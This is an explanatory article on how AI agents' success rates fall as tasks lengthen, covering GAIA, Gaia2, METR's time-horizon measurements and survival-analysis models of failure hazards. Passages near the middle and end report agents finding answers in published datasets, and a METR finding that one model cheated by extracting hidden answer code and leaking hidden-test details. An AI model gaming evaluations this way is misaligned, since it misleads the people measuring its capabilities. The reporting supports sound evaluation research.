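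Differences between questions could explain the pattern. Suppose that some questions at each level are out of the agent's reach and that the product rule holds for the rest. Claude Opus 4 High's scores at Levels 1 and 2 then fit exactly if 24% of the questions are out of reach and the agent gets each step of the others right 98.8% of the time. Two unknowns can always be adjusted to fit two scores, so this fit doesn't test the explanation, but Level 3 allows a rough test. With the same share out of reach, Claude Opus 4 High's score there would imply an average of about 48 steps, while the same method applied to Claude 3.7 Sonnet High's scores gives about 19. The two agents faced the same Level 3 questions, so the estimates should agree. With so few questions, chance could account for the gap, but so could Level 3 questions that were out of reach for only one of the agents.

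The calculation also treats a Level 1 question as the first half of a Level 2 question, which is often wrong. Level 1 includes puzzles that need no tools. One describes which pieces of a broken-up Rubik's cube someone has found, and asks for the two colours on the missing piece. GPT-4 reasoned through it at length and answered red and yellow instead of green and white. Mialon and colleagues report that assistants in general struggled with such puzzles. These puzzles can take few steps and still be harder than a long series of web searches, so they lower the Level 1 score and the Level 2 score predicted from it.

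The highest and lowest scores are weak tests of the product rule. If Level 3 questions averaged 15 steps, the rule would give GPT-4 with plugins a 2.8% success rate, or about two correct answers out of 75. It would get none right about one time in eight, so its score of zero doesn't prove that anything beyond accumulated risk was involved. CustomGPT.ai got only two of 93 Level 1 questions wrong, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 92% to nearly 100%. The predicted Level 2 rate would then range from 85% to nearly 100%.

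### Tools, files and remembered facts

Longer GAIA questions differ from shorter ones in more than their number of steps. Level 2 questions combine tools by definition, and some questions come with spreadsheets, PDFs, images, audio or video. In 2023, GPT-4 without plugins could not open files or view images, so its chance of getting past the first step of the astronaut question was close to zero, before small risks of error could add up over later steps. Questions that require more tools are more likely to contain a step that the model has almost no chance of completing.

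GAIA provides some information for separating a task's length from the number of tools it needs. Mialon and colleagues found that the question writers' solution times rose with the number of steps, but less clearly with the number of tools. A question can thus take many steps with only a browser, or a few steps with three tools. Scores on such questions would show the effect of length more clearly than scores for GAIA's three levels do.

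An agent can also need fewer steps than a person did. GPT-4 without tools answered some questions for which people had browsed the web, mostly because it remembered facts that they had to look up. A lucky search can also save steps. One question asks in which city the Vietnamese specimens described in a 2010 paper ended up. GPT-4 with browsing ran a single search, which returned the title of a catalogue naming the Zoological Institute in St. Petersburg, so it only had to copy out the city.

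The scaffold also affects scores, apparently more on the harder questions. Princeton lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet High twice, evidently with two different scaffolds. It scored 67.9% at Level 1 and 57.7% at Level 3 with the better scaffold, and 45.3% and 23.1% with the other. The model and the questions are the same, so the steeper drop with the other scaffold must come from the scaffold or from chance. For example, a scaffold that handles failed page loads badly would lower scores more on questions that need more pages.

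CustomGPT.ai credits its result to its scaffold, which it says checks every action and tool result and has a fallback for each outside service, including seven ways to fetch a web page. These correspond to the recovery and alternative routes that slow the decline in the product rule. But the company reports no score for the same models without these measures, so their effect on the slope is unknown.

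GAIA scores only the final answer, so determining which of these causes matters most requires examining the runs themselves.

### How much a few questions can change

Princeton's 165 questions include 53 at Level 1, 86 at Level 2 and only 26 at Level 3, so each Level 3 question is worth 3.8 percentage points. Claude Opus 4 High answered 11 of the 26 correctly. If the 26 are treated as a random sample of similar questions, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 25% to 61%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet High's 15-point lead at this level is a difference of four questions.

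Two agents in the table scored higher at Level 3 than at Level 2. OpenAI's o4-mini Low scored 53.8% at Level 3 and 51.2% at Level 2, and one of two listings for Claude Opus 4 scored 30.8% at Level 3 and 27.9% at Level 2. In both cases, one fewer correct answer at Level 3 would have reversed the order.

The 23 results average 51% at Level 1, 42% at Level 2 and 28% at Level 3. Averaging largely cancels out differences between agents and runs, so the overall decline is more convincing than any single row. It doesn't cancel out the effect of which questions were chosen, because every agent got the same 26 at Level 3.

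Each row also rests on a single run. Princeton University's *Benchmark*, a page about the reliability of agents on GAIA, reports that repeated runs don't always agree. Its best agent scores 79.2% overall, and Princeton's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 High (September 2025)* reports 70.9% for the model in its title. Both scores are above 64.8%, the best overall score in the table with levels. Neither page splits its scores by level, so they don't show whether the gains came on the longer questions. Princeton has since stopped adding new models to the leaderboard, according to the project's main page, *HAL*.

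### Public answers and combined models

Anyone can download the answers to the questions that Princeton used. The official leaderboard includes a request not to repost them or train models on them, but this can't be enforced. An agent that has seen an answer, or finds it online, can skip the other steps. A ten-step question is then as easy as a two-step one, so leaked answers would flatten the slope as well as raise the scores.

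Agents do sometimes find answers this way. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), who introduced HAL in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, used a language model to search the records of runs on several benchmarks. On AssistantBench, another set of web research tasks, they found eight cases in which an agent had located the correct answer in the published dataset or a paper. They did not search the GAIA runs, so their work doesn't show how often this happened there.

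GAIA's maintainers have closed the leaderboard for the public questions, which they say "was no longer informative". They still accept results on the private test questions, whose answers only they have. This makes the 2026 score more trustworthy than one on public questions, but the official leaderboard is still biased because it shows only each entrant's best run, whereas Mialon and colleagues averaged three runs where they could.

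The leading entries also combine several models. CustomGPT.ai used Claude for reasoning, Gemini for images and OpenAI's models where they helped. In April 2026, Steel.dev, a site that tracks agent benchmarks, listed an Alibaba Cloud entry that used six model families, and warned that such scores are usually weak evidence about any one of them. This complicates comparisons between levels, which should hold the agent fixed. A system that sends harder questions to a stronger model, or makes more attempts at them, is effectively a different agent at Level 3 than at Level 1.

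The change in GAIA scores since 2023 cannot be read as a rise in the per-step success rate of language models, because the tools improved along with the models, and developers added checks and second attempts. The questions also differ, since the 2023 scores cover all 466 and the 2026 score covers only the private ones.

### Gaia2

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a successor to GAIA that shares two of its authors, records more of what an agent does. It simulates a smartphone with twelve apps, including email, a calendar, shopping and cabs. People wrote its 800 tasks, 160 for each of five abilities. The simulated clock keeps running while the agent thinks, and messages can arrive during a task.

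Gaia2's scoring program checks every action that changes something, such as sending an email or booking a cab, against the shortest list of changes that completes the task. The agent must make all of those changes and no others, and a change that depends on another must come after it. The agent can look things up any number of times without penalty. On 450 runs that people had graded, the program's verdicts matched theirs 98% of the time.

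Under these rules an agent cannot repair a mistaken change. If it puts a meeting on the wrong day and then corrects it, the run still fails. For actions that change something, this brings Gaia2 close to the simplest form of the product rule, in which every error is final. A wrong search takes time but doesn't fail the run.

Of the five groups of tasks, "Execution" tasks require several changes, such as adding a year to the age of every contact who is 24 or younger, while "Search" tasks require many lookups and a single final answer, as in GAIA. If unrepairable errors were the main problem, agents should do worse on Execution. Grok-4 did, scoring 57.5% on Search and 8.8% on Execution, as did GPT-5 with high reasoning, which scored 79.6% and 69.2%. But Claude Sonnet 4 did about equally well on both, with 59.8% and 57.9%. The tasks also differ in subject and in the apps they use, so Grok-4 may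 have had trouble making changes at all, rather than making many of them.

Gaia2 is better at isolating other kinds of difficulty. Froger and colleagues reran 160 of the tasks with random tool failures, altered tools and irrelevant messages, but kept the required changes the same. GPT-5 with high reasoning completed 35% of these noisy tasks, compared with an average of 48% across the five original groups. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 28%, compared with 38%. If the 160 tasks are typical of the rest, both models lost about a quarter of their successes.

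GPT-5 with high reasoning completed none of the tasks that had deadlines, such as ordering a cab if nobody replies within three minutes. When Froger and colleagues paused the clock while the model was thinking, it completed 34%. The steps were the same in both versions, so the whole difference came from the model's slowness.

These scores are now old. As of June 2026, the newest entries on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* dated from September 2025, and the entrants had reported their own results.

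Gaia2 also sorts its tasks by ability, not length. Its noisy tasks make a fixed set of required changes harder to carry out, so they don't isolate the effect of length. The contacts task could be adapted to do this by varying the number of people aged 24 or younger from two to forty while keeping every update equally easy. Any fall in the success rate would then come from the number of updates alone.

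## METR's measurements of success against task length

GAIA covers a narrow range of task lengths. Even at its hardest level, the people who checked the questions needed only 17.7 minutes on average. METR's tasks take people from about one second to about 30 hours. Kwa and colleagues published their first results in March 2025 and later revised them, adding two newer OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. Some figures differ between the two versions.

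### Tasks, people and agents

Kwa and colleagues combined 170 tasks from three sets:

- SWAA (software atomic actions) has 66 tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Each asks for a single choice or a short completion, such as which of four files most likely contains a password.
- HCAST has 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, lasting from 1 minute to about 30 hours. One is to repair the input files of a molecular simulation, which takes a person 9 minutes. Another, at 56 minutes, is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples.
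- RE-Bench has 7 research problems in machine learning, each with a human time of 8 hours. In one, the agent receives a language model whose table of word representations is scrambled, and has to restore as much of its performance as possible.

The team wrote the SWAA tasks because the oldest models in the comparison, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, failed everything longer than a minute. From GPT-4 onwards, every agent that tried the SWAA tasks got at least 97% of them right, but success drops abruptly at one minute, where HCAST begins. The tasks also change there from picking an answer to working with tools, so they differ in more than length.

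METR staff timed themselves on the SWAA tasks. For HCAST, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience, recorded their screens, and paid bonuses for finishing and for speed. This gave times for 76 of the 97 tasks, and researchers estimated the other 21. For RE-Bench, professionals had eight hours to score as high as they could, so the eight-hour task length is a time limit rather than a measured completion time. An agent succeeds on a RE-Bench task if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

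People also failed often, succeeding in 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and their success rate on longer tasks was often below 50%. Kwa and colleagues excluded the failures when they calculated human times. Some contractors lacked the right expertise, and the pay scheme gave contractors a reason to guess quickly or give up and move on to another task. If the contractors' results were treated like an agent's, people would have a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours, which Kwa and colleagues consider artificially low.

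Leaving out failed attempts also makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would have taken longest tend to drop out. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that counting these attempts would raise agents' horizons by 28% to 47%.

Each agent made about eight separate attempts at each task. Most models used the same simple scaffold, which let them run Python code and terminal commands, but o1 and o1-preview used different scaffolds because they struggled with tools. Success rates leveled off before the token limit, so running out of steps should explain few of the failures.

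### From success rates to a time horizon

For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts the chance of success, P, from a task's human time, t:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fit uses the values of h and β that make the agent's record of successes and failures most probable. When t equals h, P is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve is logistic, which means that the log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), form a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of human time. Similar tasks count for less in the fit. Each task in a family of n, such as crosswords of different sizes, has a weight of 1/√n.

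In the first version of the paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, or log-odds of ln(4) = 1.39, while 50% means log-odds of zero. Going from 15 to 59 minutes takes 1.98 doublings, so the log-odds fall by 1.39/1.98 = 0.70 per doubling. This is very close to ln(2), so each doubling of the time a task takes humans roughly halves the odds of success. A four-hour task is 2.02 doublings longer than 59 minutes, so its log-odds are −1.42 and the predicted success rate is 19%.

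| Human time | Success predicted for Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 59 minutes | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% |
| 4 hours | 19% |
| 8 hours | 11% |

If the risk of failure per minute were constant, an agent with the same 50% horizon would succeed on only 6% of four-hour tasks. Each figure in the table is an average over all tasks of a given length, so it doesn't show whether the agent always succeeds on some of them and always fails on others.

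Agents' success rates on particular tasks can also be far from such a curve. In the revised paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 4% on the eight-hour RE-Bench tasks and o3 averaged 40%, but they were much closer on HCAST, at 58% and 65%. RE-Bench has so few tasks that being good at one or two of them can change an agent's average a lot. Still, the tasks had the same nominal length for both agents, so length can't explain the tenfold gap.

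The 80% horizon matters more to anyone who needs a reliable agent. In the revised paper, 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1. But the two horizons aren't independent. Thomas Kwa explains in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a January 2026 note for METR, that a curve with two parameters can't fit the top and bottom of the data separately. An agent that improves only on very hard tasks can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon.

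This method can't measure horizons at higher levels of reliability. Extending the curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a 99% horizon of about 38 seconds, but that figure depends more on the shape of the curve than on data. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

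### A doubling every seven months

Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of leading models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and found a nearly straight line. In the first version of the paper, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The revised version gives 207 days, also about seven months. The 80% horizon grew at almost the same pace, doubling every 213 days in the first version.

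The trend is more certain than any single horizon because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. If a task set happens to contain many hard tasks, every agent's horizon falls together and the slope of the trend barely changes. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But successive doublings need not be equally difficult. Nguyen and Fithian found that moving from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

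Different agents did worse than task length predicted on many of the same tasks, which is a clue to why agents fail at long tasks. In the first version, human time predicted a task's average success rate well, with a correlation of 0.91 between success and the logarithm of time. Kwa and colleagues then measured how far each agent's success on a task was above or below what the task's length predicted. These differences had an average correlation of 0.40 between agents.

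If every minute of human time carried the same risk of failure, chance alone would determine which tasks of a given length an agent failed, and different agents would not tend to fail the same ones. Because they do, some tasks seem to be harder than their length suggests. Errors in the human times could explain part of this pattern, since a task whose length METR underestimated would look unexpectedly hard for every agent.

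### How older and newer agents failed

Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model from November 2023 and 32 by o1. Comparing the two sets gives some idea of what changed between generations.

| Main reason for failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated an action that had already failed | 12 | 2 |
| Gave up early or submitted without checking | 8 | 16 |
| Made an error of arithmetic or reasoning at a crucial step | 6 | 7 |
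| Made an unworkable plan or chose an unsuitable tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

Repeated failed actions almost disappeared, which Kwa and colleagues take as evidence that newer models adapt better to their mistakes. However, the columns don't cover the same tasks. Because o1 solved more of the easier tasks, its failures were on harder ones, which may be why it gave up more often.

Two attempts at a small Python debugging task illustrate the difference. GPT-4 Turbo put a backslash in the wrong place, tried many times to repair the resulting error and gave up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first mistakes were no better. It put its code in the wrong place, then broke the indentation and duplicated a function while trying to correct it. But it eventually recovered by abandoning the repairs and rewriting the whole file.

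Such recoveries are possible because a single mistake causes failure in very few of METR's tasks. An agent can usually run a program again or restore a file. The simplest product rule, under which any error is final, therefore can't explain the decline in success on these tasks.

The newer models still struggled when they had no clear feedback. Two of the tasks that were hardest relative to their length required agents to work out a hidden function when each probe counted against them. Agents also rarely looked for information before acting. In one task, the instructions mentioned a document that explained a programming interface, but agents typically guessed at the interface and read the document only after an error.

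Kwa and colleagues suspected that "messier" tasks were harder for agents, so they scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features, including a changing environment, a limited resource and a risk of irreversible mistakes. The tasks averaged 3.2 points out of 16 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score at least 9. On HCAST, each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than expected from the task's length.

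Longer tasks also tended to be messier, and few short tasks had high messiness scores. Messiness therefore probably explains part of the decline in success with length, which supports the explanation that longer tasks are harder from the start. The size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers chose features they expected to cause trouble for models. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks under an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and the cleaner group, so messiness did not slow progress.

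### New tasks and longer horizons

By the end of 2025, the best agents could do most of the tasks, so METR needed longer ones. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It also removed or changed tasks with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives five of the new estimates in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

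| Model | Original 170 tasks | Time Horizon 1.1, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

When METR re-estimated time horizons with new tasks and new software for running the tests, GPT-4's horizon fell by more than half and GPT-5's rose by more than half, though neither model had changed. METR attributes these shifts mainly to the new tasks and to chance, and less to the software. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days when METR kept the old estimates for models released before 2023. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131.

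The best agents soon approached the limits of the new task set as well. In early 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for this estimate and adds that agents at this level had become very hard to tell apart. In May, METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

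Cheating then made the estimates harder to interpret. In June, METR (2026) reported that it had caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model tested on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs with cheating. As with leaked GAIA answers, counting such runs as successes would make long tasks look easier than they are.

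In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported on METR's latest tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The 50% horizon had already risen from about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 roughly a year later, so the task length at which agents start to fail most of the time is not fixed.

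### How far the estimates can move

Most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of long tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. People had completed only 5 of them under timed conditions, and METR estimated how long the others take. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) calculated that removing the publicly available tasks would lower Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from the handful of tasks in RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores appear legitimate.

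Human times are also noisy. METR found that about 80% of individual attempts by people fall within a factor of three of the task's typical time, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated the lengths of many of the longest tasks, because the highest of many noisy readings is usually too high. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the data, measuring the effect and extrapolating backwards. The result suggested that the best agents' 50% horizons might be about 30% too long, but METR could not rule out any correction between zero and 60%.

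The estimated horizon also depends on the choice of curve. Under a logistic curve, a strong agent should almost never fail a very short task. If it does fail a few, the fitted curve flattens and reaches 50% at a longer human time. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

The same change nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours. Before the change, the 80% horizon was therefore a little over an hour, or roughly a tenth of the 50% horizon, and afterward it was back to about a quarter. Opus 4.6's success rate appears to decline unusually slowly with task length, in large part because the model occasionally failed tasks that should have been easy, for reasons that have little to do with length. When METR fitted other reasonable curves, recent 50% horizons fell by up to 35% and 80% horizons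 rose by up to 100%.

METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting program, a penalty on steep slopes that made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty in March 2026 lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models.

### What human time measures

Human time is a poor guide to the number of steps an agent needs. In a sample of 50 recordings, Kwa and colleagues found that people spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to forward a network port. A language model that remembers the command needs no step for this. Other tasks take people little time but are hard for agents. Someone who maintained METR's own software added simple comments to ten files in under five minutes, but three models failed the same task in all of about 30 runs. A contractor needed 93 minutes, so the difficulty lay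 mostly in understanding an unfamiliar project.

Basing task lengths on people who know the work well can even change the apparent rate of progress. As a check, Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, where annotators had estimated how long each task would take an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code. In the first version of the paper, the time horizons of 2024 models doubled about every 70 days on this benchmark, compared with every 104 days on METR's own tasks. Contractors then did four of the repairs that the annotators had put at under 15 minutes, and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. If the annotators underestimated times mainly for the easy tasks, older models' horizons came out too short and progress looked too fast.

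Kwa explains that a 12-hour horizon means an agent can replace 12 hours of connected human work with a 50% chance of success. It doesn't measure how long the agent can work alone, as readers often assume. It also doesn't mean that people can hand over every task shorter than 12 hours. Some work is worth automating only if the success rate is at least 98%, because mistakes do serious harm or are hard to spot.

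Kwa still defends the main result, the long-run trend that METR set out to estimate. He argues that the tasks cover such a wide range of lengths that moderate errors in human times barely affect the trend. He considers individual horizons much less precise. When METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from under two hours to more than 20, he could not say whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

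### Other kinds of work

METR's tasks come mainly from software, where programs can check the answers. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other benchmarks, including self-driving and computer use. According to Kwa, horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models' vision was poor. An agent that misreads screens risks an error at almost every click, so even a task of a few minutes can contain too many chances to fail. A weakness in one skill could therefore produce the pattern expected when risk accumulates with each step.

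The November 2026 measurements included tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America reports that models designed new tests of AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. More steps would not obviously help a model with either task, because the hard part is recognising good work.

On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Kwa expects price to roughly track an engineer's hours, and he does not know why the correlation is missing. Freelance prices may depend on urgency or the client's budget as much as on working time. But if price does track hours, SWE-Lancer is a counterexample to the idea that tasks that take humans longer always give more chances to fail, and the decline in success on METR's tasks would be due more to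 other differences among those tasks than to length alone.

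## Does the failure rate stay constant as tasks get longer?

METR chose its logistic curve to describe how success falls with task length, not to explain why. If an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of a task, each extra hour should cut its success rate by the same fraction, which gives a different curve.

### A half-life for agents

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, has standard tools for this question. A survival curve, S(t), gives the chance that a patient, a machine or an agent's run has not failed by time t. The hazard is the rate of failure at time t among those that have not yet failed. For people, the hazard of death is high in infancy, low in childhood and high again in old age. For a radioactive atom it never changes, so the survival curve is exponential:

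S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here h is the half-life. An atom that has lasted ten half-lives is as likely to last one more as a new atom is.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord applied this formula to METR's agents, with t as the time a human takes to do the task. The half-life is then the 50% time horizon, and doubling a task's length squares the success rate. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task. Under this formula, an agent is also as likely to complete one 60-minute task as it is to complete all of six 10-minute tasks.

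The curve's only adjustable number is the half-life, h, so h determines the horizon at every success rate. The horizon for a success rate of p is h × ln(p)/ln(0.5). The 80% horizon is 0.32 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about 1/7 and the 99% horizon about 1/70. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a half-life of 59 minutes, which gives a predicted 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. If horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does.

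The model also explains why METR's 50% and 80% horizons grew at almost the same pace. If the hazard halves every seven months, the horizon at every success rate doubles in the same period.

Ord fitted exponential curves to METR's results for six agents. Overall, they matched the data about as well as the logistic curves, though the fit was better for some agents and worse for others. He preferred the exponential because it is simpler, but said a formal statistical comparison was still needed.

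He inferred from the fit that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one subtask fails the whole task, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes. The second inference is weaker, because an agent that makes few errors and repairs none would produce the same shape of curve as one that makes many and immediately repairs most of them.

The exponential and logistic curves differ most on long tasks. For a four-hour task, an exponential curve with a 59-minute half-life gives a success rate of 6%, while METR's logistic curve gives 19%. Ord found a similar gap in METR's data on people, who succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, they would have succeeded 0.4% of the time at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. People might be better at correcting mistakes, or the average might combine people of different ability, which would flatten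 the curve even if each person's hazard were constant. Ord noted that differences between tasks could flatten the agents' curves in the same way.

### Fits with a falling hazard

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has one more adjustable number, the shape κ:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

When κ = 1, this is Ord's exponential model, with a constant hazard. When κ is above 1, the hazard rises over time, as it does for a car part that wears out. When κ is below 1, the hazard falls, so a run that survives the start will probably keep going.

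Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every model and for people. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. If these values described what happens during a task, an agent's hazard at κ = 0.6 would fall by 24% each time its progress through the task doubled, and a person's would fall by 35%. Hamilton concluded that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, whereas models have a higher background rate of random failure. Stronger models had lower hazards overall, but κ showed no clear link with model size.

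These results changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), he wrote that agents probably don't have a constant hazard after all. He was persuaded because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well.

The table shows what the change means for an agent with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The Weibull column uses κ = 0.6, which Ord gives as the typical value for agents.

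| Human time | Constant hazard | METR's logistic curve | Weibull, κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 80% | 74% |
| 59 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 19% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 11% | 9% |

On long tasks, the Weibull and logistic curves predict nearly the same success rates, and if either is right, the constant-hazard curve's predictions are far too low. On short tasks, the Weibull curve predicts the lowest success rates of the three.

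Hamilton's value for people matches the gap Ord noticed. With κ = 0.37 and a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours, people would complete 22% of 12-hour tasks. But this doesn't show that people correct their mistakes better than agents do, because METR's contractors varied in expertise. If some people in a group couldn't do a task and the rest usually could, the group would show the same pattern of early failures followed by few later ones.

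Claude Opus 4.5 also puzzled Ord. It had a very long 50% horizon but only an ordinary 80% horizon, so he expected its κ to be low, like that of people. But Hamilton's estimate was close to those for the other agents. Ord suspected there was too little data on any single model.

### Easy and hard tasks in one average

Ord and Hamilton both treated METR's curve as if it showed when runs fail within a task. But METR recorded only whether each run succeeded in the end, and it never tested one task at several lengths, so its success rates at ten minutes and four hours come from different tasks. Ord and Hamilton's reading relies on the prefix assumption, that the first ten minutes of a four-hour task are as hard as a ten-minute task. Researchers can test that assumption with experiments on controlled tasks, but not with METR's curves.

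Even if the hazard is constant within every task, averaging over tasks can make it look as if it falls. This would happen, for example, if half the tasks at every length had a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half had one of 1,000 minutes.

| Human time | Success on the hard half | Success on the easy half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 50% | 99% | 75% |
| 60 minutes | 2% | 96% | 49% |
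| 240 minutes | almost 0% | 85% | 42% |

The average success rate falls quickly at first and then hardly at all. A single constant hazard that gave 75% at 10 minutes would give 17% at 60 minutes and 0.1% at 240. The hazard calculated from the averages alone falls fiftyfold, from 3.5% per minute to 0.07%. A Weibull curve through the averages at 10 and 240 minutes has a κ of 0.34, close to Hamilton's value for people.

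The average hazard appears to fall because easy tasks make up more of the successes as tasks get longer. At 10 minutes, a third of the successes are on hard tasks. At 240 minutes, almost none are, so the average reflects only the low hazard of the easy tasks. Demographers have known this effect since the 1970s and call the hidden differences "frailty", because the frailest members of a population die first and leave the sturdier ones behind.

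Differences between tasks can even hide a rising hazard. Suppose the two kinds of task keep their 50% horizons of 10 and 1,000 minutes, but the hazard within each task now rises in proportion to progress (κ = 2). The averages become 75%, 50% and 48%, levelling off even more than before, although every agent is now more likely to fail the further it gets into a task.

### What a single curve can rule out

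Zhao (2026) turned this objection into an exact result in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. In Zhao's model, each task has its own difficulty, which multiplies a hazard with the same Weibull shape in every task. The distribution of difficulties can take any form, but it must be the same for short and long tasks.

Under these assumptions, the κ of the average curve is never higher than the shape within tasks. A fitted κ of 0.6 therefore means only that the shape within tasks is at least 0.6, so the hazard within tasks could be falling (a shape of 0.6), constant (1) or rising (2, for example). In one simulation where every task had a constant hazard but tasks differed greatly from each other, Zhao obtained a fitted κ of 0.53.

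The same bound holds for β, the slope of METR's logistic curve. If an agent's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, β is at most 1, and a mixture of tasks with constant hazards could produce the curve exactly. If the ratio is higher, β exceeds 1, and within Zhao's model only a rising hazard could produce the curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons of 15 and 59 minutes have a ratio of almost exactly a quarter.

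Whether a model's estimated β is above 1 also depends on the tasks. With METR's original 170 tasks, Zhao's estimate was above 1 for 15 of 32 models. With the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1, it was above 1 for only one of 20. GPT-5's estimate fell from 1.11 to 0.79. Zhao gives no margins of error for these estimates, so the values just above 1 are weak evidence of a rising hazard.

The bound undermines both Hamilton's reading of the data and Ord's change of mind. Neither Hamilton nor Ord has shown that agents become less likely to fail as they progress through a task. The bound doesn't confirm Ord's original model either, because the hazard could still fall within a task whenever κ or β is below 1. To narrow the range, researchers need to run each task several times, which would show how much success depends on the task and how much on chance.

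### How much tasks of the same length differ

The objection matters only if tasks of equal length differ a lot in difficulty. Moss (2026), in the LessWrong post *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, estimated these differences with item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method uses many students' answers to many exam questions to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. Moss treated models as students and tasks as questions. Average difficulty rose with the logarithm of the time humans take, but each task could be harder or easier than average for its length.

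Tasks of the same length differed widely in how hard they were for the models. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. At two standard deviations, the factor was more than 20.

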